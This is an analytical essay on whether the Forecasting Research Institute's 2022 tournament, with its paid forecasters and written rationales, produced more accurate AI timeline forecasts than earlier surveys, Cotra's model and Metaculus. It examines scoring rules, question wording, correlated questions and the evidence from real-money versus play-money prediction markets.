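# Whether forecasts made with financial incentives and written rationales are more accurate than earlier AI timeline estimates

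## The question and the forecasts it compares

An AI timeline estimate is a date, or a probability by some date, for the arrival of a defined level of advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers have produced such estimates by polling their colleagues, modelling when enough computing power becomes affordable, and pooling volunteers' guesses on forecasting websites. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute paid people to forecast, had them argue in teams between June and October, and asked them to explain their forecasts in writing. The questions covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, including a few on when advanced AI would arrive.

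In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a July 2023 post written with the institute, Hadshar said it was unclear whether to expect the XPT forecasts to be more or less accurate than previous estimates. She noted that the XPT forecasters had a financial incentive to be accurate and may have spent more time thinking and writing than many earlier forecasters. A large share of them were also superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics, who may be less prone to groupthink than specialists. But she found limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates, or to unprecedented events.

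Her question contains two claims, that the tournament's forecasts are more accurate than earlier estimates and that the payments and written rationales made them so. If the organisers simply recruited better forecasters, the first claim could be true and the second false. In that case, copying the payments and rationales without the recruitment would not improve accuracy.

### How the tournament worked

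Karger, also an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, described its history in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a table of his own estimates of the risks to humanity, and people were citing it widely. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group the same questions. They spent about six months on definitions alone, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

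The superforecasters came from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers and which won a forecasting competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project picked the top 2% of its volunteers each year, named them superforecasters and put them together in teams the following year. To recruit experts, the XPT's organisers wrote to academic laboratories, companies and think tanks and asked their professional contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample of experts willing to give four months to the project, and he does not claim that they represent experts in general.

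Hadshar splits the final count of 169 into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar's companion post on AI risk repeats that split but reports answers from 88 superforecasters. The two figures were probably swapped, so the correct split would be 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted two details from the full report that matter for interpreting the experts' timelines. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts are a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the overall numbers.

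Participants first forecast alone and then joined mixed teams of superforecasters and experts, revising their figures and reasons over four stages. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' main arguments for their different forecasts. Members exchanged these arguments in comment threads, where a dozen or so people posted under mostly anonymous usernames. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time discussion of the question had died down. Karger, who read the threads as an administrator, found some conversations of very high quality and others that reminded him of two ten-year-olds quarrelling over something neither understood. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts.

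The organisers offered recruits between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy, for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. They also promised a training module that had improved people's forecasts in a randomised trial. The minimum commitment comes to 36 to 48 hours, spread over dozens of questions. One participant noted that an initial forecast on a single pandemic question took about 90 minutes. Over those three to four months, a typical participant may have spent only an hour or two on the date of advanced AI.

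The institute used different financial incentives for near-term and distant questions. For questions that the organisers could settle by the stated criteria within a few years, it held grant money in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It used a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected payoff when they report the probability they really believe. A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, so for distant questions the institute instead paid people for predicting other participants' answers, a method it calls reciprocal scoring. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants' own forecasts on the long-run questions about existential risk carried no payment, and the report concentrates on those unpaid forecasts. Hadshar describes the same arrangement for every question with a date after 2030. The XPT's figures for 2050 and 2100 therefore come from people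 who were paid for predicting other participants' answers, not for the accuracy of their own forecasts.

The organisers also offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other people's answers well, hoping that these two skills might be early signs of reliable long-range forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains the theory behind the whole design. Experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and team competition with prizes would keep both honest. The group was then supposed to converge on good answers, but it did not converge.

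### The XPT's AI timelines

Two of the tournament's questions bear directly on when advanced AI arrives. In one, participants gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI means, roughly, AI able to do the full range of human cognitive work, and the organisers used Bostrom's verdict as a stand-in for a definition. In the other, participants gave a date for "advanced AI", which the organisers spelled out as a single publicly known system that could do four things:

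- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human;
- answer questions competently across diverse fields of expertise;
- solve interview-level programming problems from a benchmark named APPS;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Hadshar reports the following medians. "Domain experts" are participants who specialize in the subject of the question, here AI. "All experts" also includes the specialists in nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk generally.

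| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| People answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| People answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |

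Thirty AI experts gave a probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, but only five answered the Bostrom question and nine gave a date for advanced AI. Around a third of the superforecasters answered these timeline questions. The median of five answers can move a long way if one person changes theirs, so the experts' 9% for 2030 is weak evidence, and so is its difference from the superforecasters' 1%.

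The two XPT groups gave median forecasts fourteen years apart, 2046 and 2060, although both worked under the same payments, wrote rationales for the same prizes and argued with each other for the same months. Incentives and rationales therefore cannot explain the gap, which is a difficulty for anyone who credits the tournament's methods. There is also no single XPT timeline, so anyone asking whether it beats an earlier estimate has to say which group's median they mean.

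For shorter timelines, the teams' rationales cited the recent pace of progress and the possibility that scaling laws, the regularities by which models improve with more computing power and data, would continue to hold. Teams also thought a war might set off an AI arms race. For longer timelines, they expected that progress would need new breakthroughs, that training data might run short and that the last stretch would be the hardest. Some teams cited the earlier estimates as grounds for caution, arguing that forecasters of advanced AI, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had a poor record and that the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus leaned towards optimism about AI. The XPT's forecasts therefore partly reflect these teams' doubts about the earlier estimates.

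After the tournament, the institute asked participants further questions in a closing survey, without incentives or collaboration. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as deeply as that would. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. They gave a 3.8% chance to transformative AI (TAI), defined as a year in which world GDP exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. These answers are hard to reconcile with the same people's tournament forecasts. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so some respondents may have answered before seeing it and others after.

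### The earlier estimates and how people made them

The XPT's forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the question is whether those forecasts are more accurate than estimates published before that date. Hadshar compares the XPT forecasts with three kinds of earlier estimates.

The most familiar earlier estimates come from surveys of machine-learning researchers. Grace and colleagues (2017) asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2018) and Zhang and colleagues (2019) used roughly similar definitions and got 2068 and 2060. Respondents to such surveys answer once, on their own, and receive no reward for accuracy.

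In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the biological anchors model to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. By TAI she meant software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution, a looser standard than the closing survey's 15% growth. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train TAI, using reference points from biology such as the computation a human brain performs. She then projected when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be within reach by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her median date for TAI itself was 2050, which she revised to 2040 in 2022.

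Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, and revise them at any time, for points and reputation. On the day the XPT closed, the Metaculus community gave a 50% chance of a "weak" form of AGI by 2028 and of a "strong" form by 2040. The XPT's four criteria for advanced AI are harder to meet than the weak definition and easier than the strong one, yet the superforecasters' date of 2060 is decades later than both Metaculus dates.

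It is tempting to call all of these informal by comparison with a tournament. The word suits some of them badly:

| Estimate | Paid for accuracy | Written reasons | Long deliberation | Forecasters chosen for their record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Directly to 2030; after that, for predicting others' answers | Yes, with prizes | Four months, in teams | Yes |
| XPT AI experts | Same | Same | Same | No, chosen for subject knowledge |
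| Researcher surveys, 2017–2019 | No | No | No | No, chosen for subject knowledge |
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | No | Yes, a very long report | Yes, by a single analyst | No |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | No, points only | Optional comments | Open-ended revision | No, open to all |

Cotra explained her reasoning about timelines at far greater length than any XPT team did, and in a form that lets a critic change one input and see how the date changes. If written reasons improve accuracy, her estimate should benefit too. The XPT added financial incentives and the selection of forecasters. Hadshar's narrow description of its results as the first incentivised forecasts of AI timelines from superforecasters is correct.

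The medians of the XPT's paid forecasts are also similar to the older ones. The superforecasters' median of 2060 is close to those of the researcher surveys, and the AI experts' median of 2046 lies between Cotra's two medians. The match is loose because the definitions differ.

Hadshar's comparison also includes Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong competitive record. Their estimate dates from 21 January 2023, nearly three months after the XPT closed, so it is not strictly an earlier one. They gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. They defined AGI as a system that passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts. For the same years, the XPT's superforecasters gave 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% to Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and their definitions differ, but 31% against 1% for 2030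 is still a large gap between two groups that would both cite forecasting skill as their qualification. Forecasters with good records can therefore give very different timelines.

Some of the XPT's forecasts can now be checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, including several on AI benchmarks but neither of the two timeline questions. The first date in the Bostrom question is 2030. Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of forecasts about AI progress. Researchers can use LEAP to follow how forecasts change as evidence comes in, which they cannot do with the XPT because it closed on a fixed date.

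### The argument for "yes"

Hadshar listed considerations and left them unweighed. Someone who wanted to turn them into a case for the XPT would need something like this:

1. People who stand to gain money from accuracy forecast more accurately than people who do not.
2. This holds even when the outcome is decades away and the money has to depend on something other than the outcome.
3. Writing out reasons, and arguing over them for months, makes forecasts more accurate.
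4. Superforecasters are more accurate than other forecasters, and remain so when the subject is AI.
5. Accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years carries over to questions that take decades.
6. The earlier estimates lacked these advantages or had less of them.
7. So readers should expect the XPT's AI timelines to be more accurate than the earlier estimates.

The conclusion can be true even if the premises about money and rationales are false. If superforecasters' skill extends to AI and to long horizons, their forecasts could be more accurate than the surveys even though the payments and the writing contributed nothing. It is also possible that payment and rationales each improve accuracy by a small amount that a laboratory experiment could detect, but that the panel's general picture of AI progress is wrong by enough to outweigh the gain.

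The AI experts' median forecast of 2046 is more direct evidence of the methods' effect, because it doesn't depend on the premise about superforecasters. Like the respondents to the researcher surveys, these experts knew the subject, but they also had money at stake, wrote rationales and spent months in teams. Their median was 14 to 22 years earlier than the surveys' dates. But almost everything else differed too. The XPT's definition of advanced AI was easier to meet than the surveys' definition of HLMI, and the XPT took place three to five years after the surveys appeared, a period when language models improved rapidly. Nearly half the experts in the tournament had links to a movement that takes the possibility of early advanced AI seriously. The 2046 median also comes from only nine AI experts.

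## What it would take to call one timeline more accurate than another

Forecasters judge accuracy by comparing the probabilities people gave with what then happened. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. Let p be the probability that someone gave to "yes", and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The Brier score runs from 0, for certainty in the right answer, to 1, for certainty in the wrong one. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

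Log score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

Log scores are at most zero, and higher is better. They differ most from Brier scores on confident mistakes. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost exactly 1, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2.

Both are proper scoring rules, like the one the XPT used for its near-term questions. Under the Brier score, if a forecaster believes the probability is b but reports p, her expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which rearranges to (p − b)² + b(1 − b). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is smallest when p equals b, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A rule based on the absolute difference between p and o would lack this property, because anyone who thought an event less likely than not would do best to report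 zero. An organiser who pays by a proper scoring rule therefore gives people no reason to misreport their beliefs, though the payment may not make those beliefs more accurate.

Calibration is a different standard. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 30% of the events she considers 30% likely happen, and likewise for every other probability. A single forecast isn't enough to check this. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a good score. If a fifth of the questions on a website resolve "yes", a person who answers 20% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. Someone who can tell the likely events from the unlikely ones will get a better (lower) score.

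Forecasts of AGI have no such record to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and staff checked it.

### What a single event in 2030 could show

Three of the forecasts for 2030 can serve as an example if we treat them as answers to the same question, which they are not. The XPT's superforecasters gave 1%, its AI experts gave 9%, and Samotsvety (2023), the small group of competitive forecasters, gave 31%. Their scores would be as follows.

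| Forecast | Brier score if AGI arrives by 2030 | Log score if it arrives | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 9% | 0.828 | −2.41 | 0.008 | −0.09 |
| 31% | 0.476 | −1.17 | 0.096 | −0.37 |

A likelihood ratio shows how strongly an outcome should shift someone's confidence between two forecasts. It is the probability that one forecaster gave to the outcome, divided by the probability that the other gave it. If AGI arrives by 2030, the ratio between Samotsvety and the superforecasters is 0.31/0.01, or 31 to 1 in Samotsvety's favour. If AGI does not arrive, the ratio is 0.99/0.69, or about 1.4 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. (The gap between two log scores is the logarithm of this ratio.)

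Suppose a reader believes that one of the two groups has the right probability and thinks each is equally likely to be right. If AGI arrives, she should become about 97% confident in Samotsvety's figure. If it does not, she should be only about 59% confident in the superforecasters' figure. About ten independent questions with the same pair of forecasts would all have to resolve "no" to provide evidence as strong as one "yes".

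Even if 31% is exactly the right probability, there is a 69% chance that 2030 passes without AGI and the superforecasters' 1% forecast gets the better score. The absence of AGI in January 2031 would therefore be very weak evidence that the paid superforecasters were more accurate.

An arrival would be strong evidence against the 1% forecast, but weak evidence about the tournament's methods, which also produced the AI experts' 9%. It also would not show that 31% was the right number, since a forecast of 80% would have scored better.

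The same asymmetry applies to the XPT's dates. The superforecasters' 90% interval for advanced AI begins in 2035, so they gave about a 5% chance that it would arrive earlier. A system that met the criteria in 2032, 28 years before their median date, would count heavily against their forecast, while reaching the end of 2035 without one would barely support it.

### How much several AI questions add

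Scoring more questions would help, but less so when their outcomes depend on the same thing. Among the XPT questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI results. Three are language models' scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. All four depended on how fast language models improved after 2022, so a forecaster who misjudged that would do badly on all of them.

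A formula from sampling theory shows what this costs. For each question, take the difference between two forecasters' scores. Suppose these differences all have variance s² and that any two of them have correlation r. The average over k questions then has variance (s²/k)(1 + (k − 1)r), whereas the average over n independent questions has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of questions:

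n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to n = 4/3.1, or about 1.3, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps. Forty would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent questions, and the limit is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, however many are added. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but the conclusion is much the same for any high correlation.

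Questions on other subjects are less correlated, but a good score on them is weaker evidence of good judgement about AI. The price of hydrogen in 2024, for example, has little to do with how well language models do mathematics. Extra dates on a single question also add little. The superforecasters' probabilities for Bostrom's affirmation by 2030, 2050 and 2100 all concern the timing of one event.

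### The forecasts answer different questions

Of the three forecasts for 2030, only the 1% and the 9% are about the same question, whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The 31% is about an adversarial Turing test. To pass, a machine has to convince at least half the judges that it is more human than at least a third of the real people taking part.

Samotsvety saw that this definition might exclude a machine long after it had become economically powerful, because judges could still identify it as a machine. The group therefore told its forecasters to read the definition "in spirit", which avoids absurd results but leaves each person to decide what that means. Eight people answered, with probabilities for 2030 between 20% and 40%, and the 31% is their average.

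The other timelines use further definitions:

| Target | What has to happen | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's affirmation (XPT) | Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | One philosopher's statement |
| Advanced AI (XPT) | One publicly known system passes tests of conversation, knowledge, programming and learning a video game | Published test results |
| Weak AGI (Metaculus) | A system meets an easier set of criteria than the XPT's | Published test results |
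| Strong AGI (Metaculus) | A system meets some of the XPT's criteria and some further ones | Published test results |
| AGI (Samotsvety) | A system passes the Turing test described above | A test, read "in spirit" |
| HLMI (researcher surveys) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | A judgement about what is feasible |
| AGI (XPT closing survey) | Cheap AI can fully substitute for human labour, or transforms the world as deeply | A judgement about the economy |
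| TAI (Cotra) | Software changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | A judgement about history |
| TAI (XPT closing survey) | World GDP in one year exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15% | Economic statistics |

Sarma and colleagues divide forecast targets into three stages. A capability first exists, then people deploy it widely, and then it visibly changes society. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first stage and economists the last, so one person can predict AGI by 2030, another can predict no major effect on employment until 2045, and both can be right. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. AI may spread much faster than that, but the date it passes a capability test and the date economic growth crosses a threshold could still be many years apart.

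Some of the criteria could also go unmet for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. One XPT team, whose comments Hadshar reproduces, doubted that anyone would aim for exactly the four skills in the advanced-AI question. It thought the criteria might not be met until there was a much more capable system, whose makers would not treat *Montezuma's Revenge* as a priority. Another team listed the difficulty of convincing Bostrom among the obstacles to a "yes".

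Differences in definition do not explain every disagreement. An easier target must be at least as probable as a harder one by any given date. Sarma and colleagues mention robotics thresholds among Metaculus's criteria, while none of the XPT's four points requires a robot. Anyone who gave the harder target, Metaculus's strong AGI, a 50% chance by 2040 should therefore have given the XPT's advanced AI at least 50% by then, two decades before the superforecasters' date. While still forecasting, one XPT team worked out that Metaculus would put the XPT's question earlier than Metaculus's own AGI question, and concluded that the Metaculus community was underestimating how hard it is for one system to do several tasks. This disagreement is about AI itself, and events could show which side was closer.

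### The superforecasters' incompatible answers

The XPT participants' answers vary a great deal with the definition. The superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, but in the closing survey they gave 13% for AGI and 3.8% for TAI by 2070. These forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because a person can expect a machine to pass four tests by 2060 and still think that a full substitute for human labour is much further off.

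The figures for Bostrom's affirmation are harder to reconcile with a 13% chance of AGI. A straight line between the superforecasters' 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100 gives about 42% in 2070. To hold both views, the superforecasters would have to expect Bostrom to affirm AGI in many cases where AI still could not replace human workers.

The closing survey asked about growth above 15% twice, once under the name TAI for 2070 and once in a separate question for 2100. All three groups gave a lower probability for 2100 than for 2070, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The figures below are medians, and the tournament figures cover only participants who also answered the closing survey.

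| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI, defined by growth above 15%, by 2070 (closing survey) | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (closing survey) | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth above 15% by 2100 (tournament) | 2.75% | 16.9% | 25% |

Assuming the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves by giving the later date a lower probability than the earlier one. Otherwise, the group median for the later date would have been at least as high. The most likely cause is that one question introduced the threshold as a definition of transformative AI while the other asked only about growth, so respondents had different things in mind. Hadshar found a similar inconsistency about AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, which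 means by 2072, only two years later. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%.

The closing survey's lack of payment and teamwork might have contributed to the low figures, as might the change in respondents. Seventy-eight superforecasters completed the survey, whereas only about 30 had answered the timeline questions in the tournament. ChatGPT's release during the survey is a poor explanation, because an impressive new system should have raised people's probabilities for AGI.

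Hadshar's colleagues also made an indirect estimate by putting the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs, spending and efficiency into Cotra's model and leaving the rest of it unchanged. This gave about a 35% chance that the computation for TAI would be affordable by 2070. Hadshar warns against reading this as the forecasters' own view, since the result depends on Cotra's other assumptions, but it is roughly nine times the probability they gave when asked about TAI directly.

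The superforecasters' direct answers about AGI and TAI are far more sceptical than any of the earlier estimates, but their date for advanced AI is not. Anyone scoring them in 2070 will therefore have to decide which answer counts as their timeline.

### How wording moves the researcher surveys

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in its surveys of researchers by giving different wordings to random subsets of respondents. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked most participants about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and a smaller group about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and full automation a 50% chance within 122 years.

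Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023 and found the same thing:

| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The surveyors call the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates surprising and do not claim to know its cause. They note that the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the automation question had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and had named a job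 they thought would be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. The gap is much smaller for early arrival. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance to HLMI by 2027 and to full automation by 2037.

The other experiment changed only the form of the question. The surveyors asked half the respondents for the probability that HLMI would arrive within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. They asked the other half for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Both forms logically describe the same probability curve, but in 2023 respondents who got fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away, while those who got fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Fixed years also produced later estimates in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of researchers, used both forms as well.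 According to Grace and colleagues, who averaged the two, nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers.

The XPT asked forecasters for the date when advanced AI would arrive, but for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by each of several fixed years. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, while linear interpolation between their probabilities for Bostrom's affirmation reaches 50% around 2077. The different definitions could explain some of the gap, but the difference in question form would also push the second date later.

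The form of the question may also explain part of the gap between the AI experts' median of 2046 and the later dates from the older surveys. The 2046 median came from the fixed-probability form, which tends to produce earlier dates, while the AI Impacts surveys average both forms. In 2023, the fixed-probability answer for HLMI was 17 years, seven years shorter than the combined answer of 24, because of the question's form alone. If the form had a similar effect on the XPT's nine AI experts, a good part of the gap would be due to it rather than to payments or rationales.

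The method of pooling answers can also shift a date. The AI Impacts surveyors fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50%. The XPT's organisers took the median of individual answers. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the averaged curve put full automation 122 years away, but the median answer was 100 years.

### What a fair test needs

Testing whether the XPT's timelines are more accurate than the earlier estimates would require forecasts from both on the same questions, asked in the same form, resolved by the same criteria and pooled by the same method. The questions would also have to be numerous and varied enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the result. Comparing forecasts of quantities that both sides predicted, such as the cost of computing power, comes closer to this test than comparing dates for AGI.

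The forecasts should also date from the same day, because a later forecaster knows more. AI Impacts' 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Nobody paid those respondents for accuracy or asked them to argue in teams. The surveyors invited authors from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but the newcomers' opinions were similar to the original groups'. Most of the change must have come from what people had seen in the meantime.

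Samotsvety changed its mind even faster. Its previous public estimate gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, by late 2042, so it dates from late 2022, around the time the XPT closed. In January 2023, the dates by which its members gave AGI a 50% chance averaged 2041. Nearly the same people took part both times. They attributed the change to more thinking, time spent using the latest systems, and the applications others were building. Some of the gap between 31% and 1% for 2030 may therefore reflect when the two groups answered rather than how well they forecast.

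Later forecasters can also read the earlier forecasts. One XPT team cited Cotra's revised timeline, Metaculus's dates and the AI Impacts survey in its rationale. Forecasters in a tournament could match the accuracy of the earlier estimates by copying them, and could improve on them by adding a few months of news, even if the incentives had no effect.

Even a perfectly matched comparison between the XPT and a survey could not show that payments and rationales caused a difference in accuracy, because different people took part in each. Inviting a different mix of people could move a survey's headline date by decades, even if nothing else changed. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia put a 50% chance of HLMI 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away.

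Random assignment removes this problem. An experimenter would recruit one pool of people and randomly divide them into four groups: one paid for accuracy, one required to write rationales, one with both conditions and one with neither. All four would answer the same questions over the same weeks. The effect of payment would be the difference in scores between paid and unpaid people, averaged over those who wrote rationales and those who did not. The effect of rationales would be calculated the same way. The design would also show whether payment only works when people also write rationales, for example because they write more carefully when money depends on the result.

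The groups not paid for accuracy should still receive a fee, and average pay should be the same in every group, to separate the effect of rewarding accuracy from the effect of paying people more. AI Impacts offered its 2016 respondents money for completing a 12-minute survey, whereas the XPT paid for accuracy. The experimenter would also have to score everyone in the group they were originally assigned to. Half the XPT's experts dropped out, and if people not paid for accuracy leave more often than the others, those who stay may be unusually keen.

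The XPT's closing survey was unpaid, but it also came later and involved no teamwork, so comparing it with the earlier forecasts can't isolate the effect of payment. For growth above 15% by 2100, the AI experts' median was 25% with payment and teamwork and 5% without, while the superforecasters' median hardly moved. The experts' 25% came from only five people, and their 5% from 23.

People who have argued with each other for months influence one another's answers, so an experimenter who lets forecasters work in teams has to randomly assign whole teams and account for the grouping when calculating the sample size. The formula for correlated questions also applies to teammates. If the errors of twelve people in a team have a correlation of 0.5, the team counts as fewer than two independent forecasters.

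## Whether paying forecasters makes them more accurate

Payment could improve a set of forecasts by getting people to work harder, attracting better forecasters, or discouraging people from saying things for effect. For example, an AI researcher may give an earlier date to sound visionary or a later one to sound sober. She has a reason not to do this if a less accurate forecast costs her money.

Once an organiser has chosen the panel, paying its members can make them more accurate only by getting them to work harder or answer more honestly, though it may also affect who drops out. The XPT's organisers offered the money while they were still recruiting, so it may also have affected who joined.

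### How much a scoring rule pays for accuracy

Suppose an organiser pays forecasters by the quadratic rule, which bases payment on the Brier score. A forecaster receives $1,000 × (1 − (q − o)²), where q is the probability she reports and o is the outcome (1 or 0). If she believes the probability is p, reporting q instead lowers her expected payment by $1,000 × (p − q)².

| Believes | Reports | Expected loss on a $1,000 stake |
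|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | $10.00 |
| 20% | 19% | $0.10 |
| 9% | 1% | $6.40 |
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.08 |

Under the quadratic rule, halving an error cuts the loss to a quarter, so people have almost no reason to refine a forecast that is already close to what they believe. The incentive is weakest in absolute terms for very small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% can understate it by at most one percentage point, which costs ten cents. The log score penalizes such errors more. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% costs about a third as much as reporting 10% instead of 20% under the log score, but less than a hundredth as much under the quadratic rule.

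The 9% and 1% in the table are the median probabilities that the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, gave to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030. An expert who believed 9% but reported 1% to fit in with the superforecasters would give up $6.40 on a $1,000 stake, a loss many people would accept to avoid an argument.

The financial return on effort is just as small. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an event at 20% and expects an evening of reading to move her estimate to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. The reading would raise her expected payment by $10. If the organiser spread $5,000 per person over 50 questions, the stake on each would be $100 and the reading would raise her expected payment by $1. A forecaster who did the reading for that amount would probably be motivated by curiosity or pride.

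### Real money against play money

Most of the direct evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared prices for 208 American football games on TradeSports, where traders bet their own money, and NewsFutures, where they bet play money. The prices on both sites had an average Brier score of 0.219 (lower is better). The researchers also entered the prices in a forecasting contest against 1,947 people. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th. The contestants' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.227, so pooling opinions through a market seems to have improved accuracy slightly, but using real money does not seem to have improved it further.

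The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge. Traders chose which site to join. The richest NewsFutures players could bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so their play money had some value. Football fans also follow the sport closely without being paid to. Servan-Schreiber was chief executive of NewsFutures. Play money may even have an advantage, because traders can get rich in it only by predicting well, whereas people who bet heavily with real money may have earned or inherited it elsewhere.

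Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets*, again found no clear difference for team sports, but real-money markets were significantly more accurate on other events, including the daily direction of the Dow Jones share index and a small mixed set with tennis, golf and politics. They suggested that this was because anyone can look up bookmakers' odds on a football game, whereas on other subjects the people who know most trade where they can profit from their knowledge. They also noted that losing traders run out of real money and leave. Both explanations concern who trades, so neither is a reason to expect that paying a panel the organisers have already chosen would make it more accurate.

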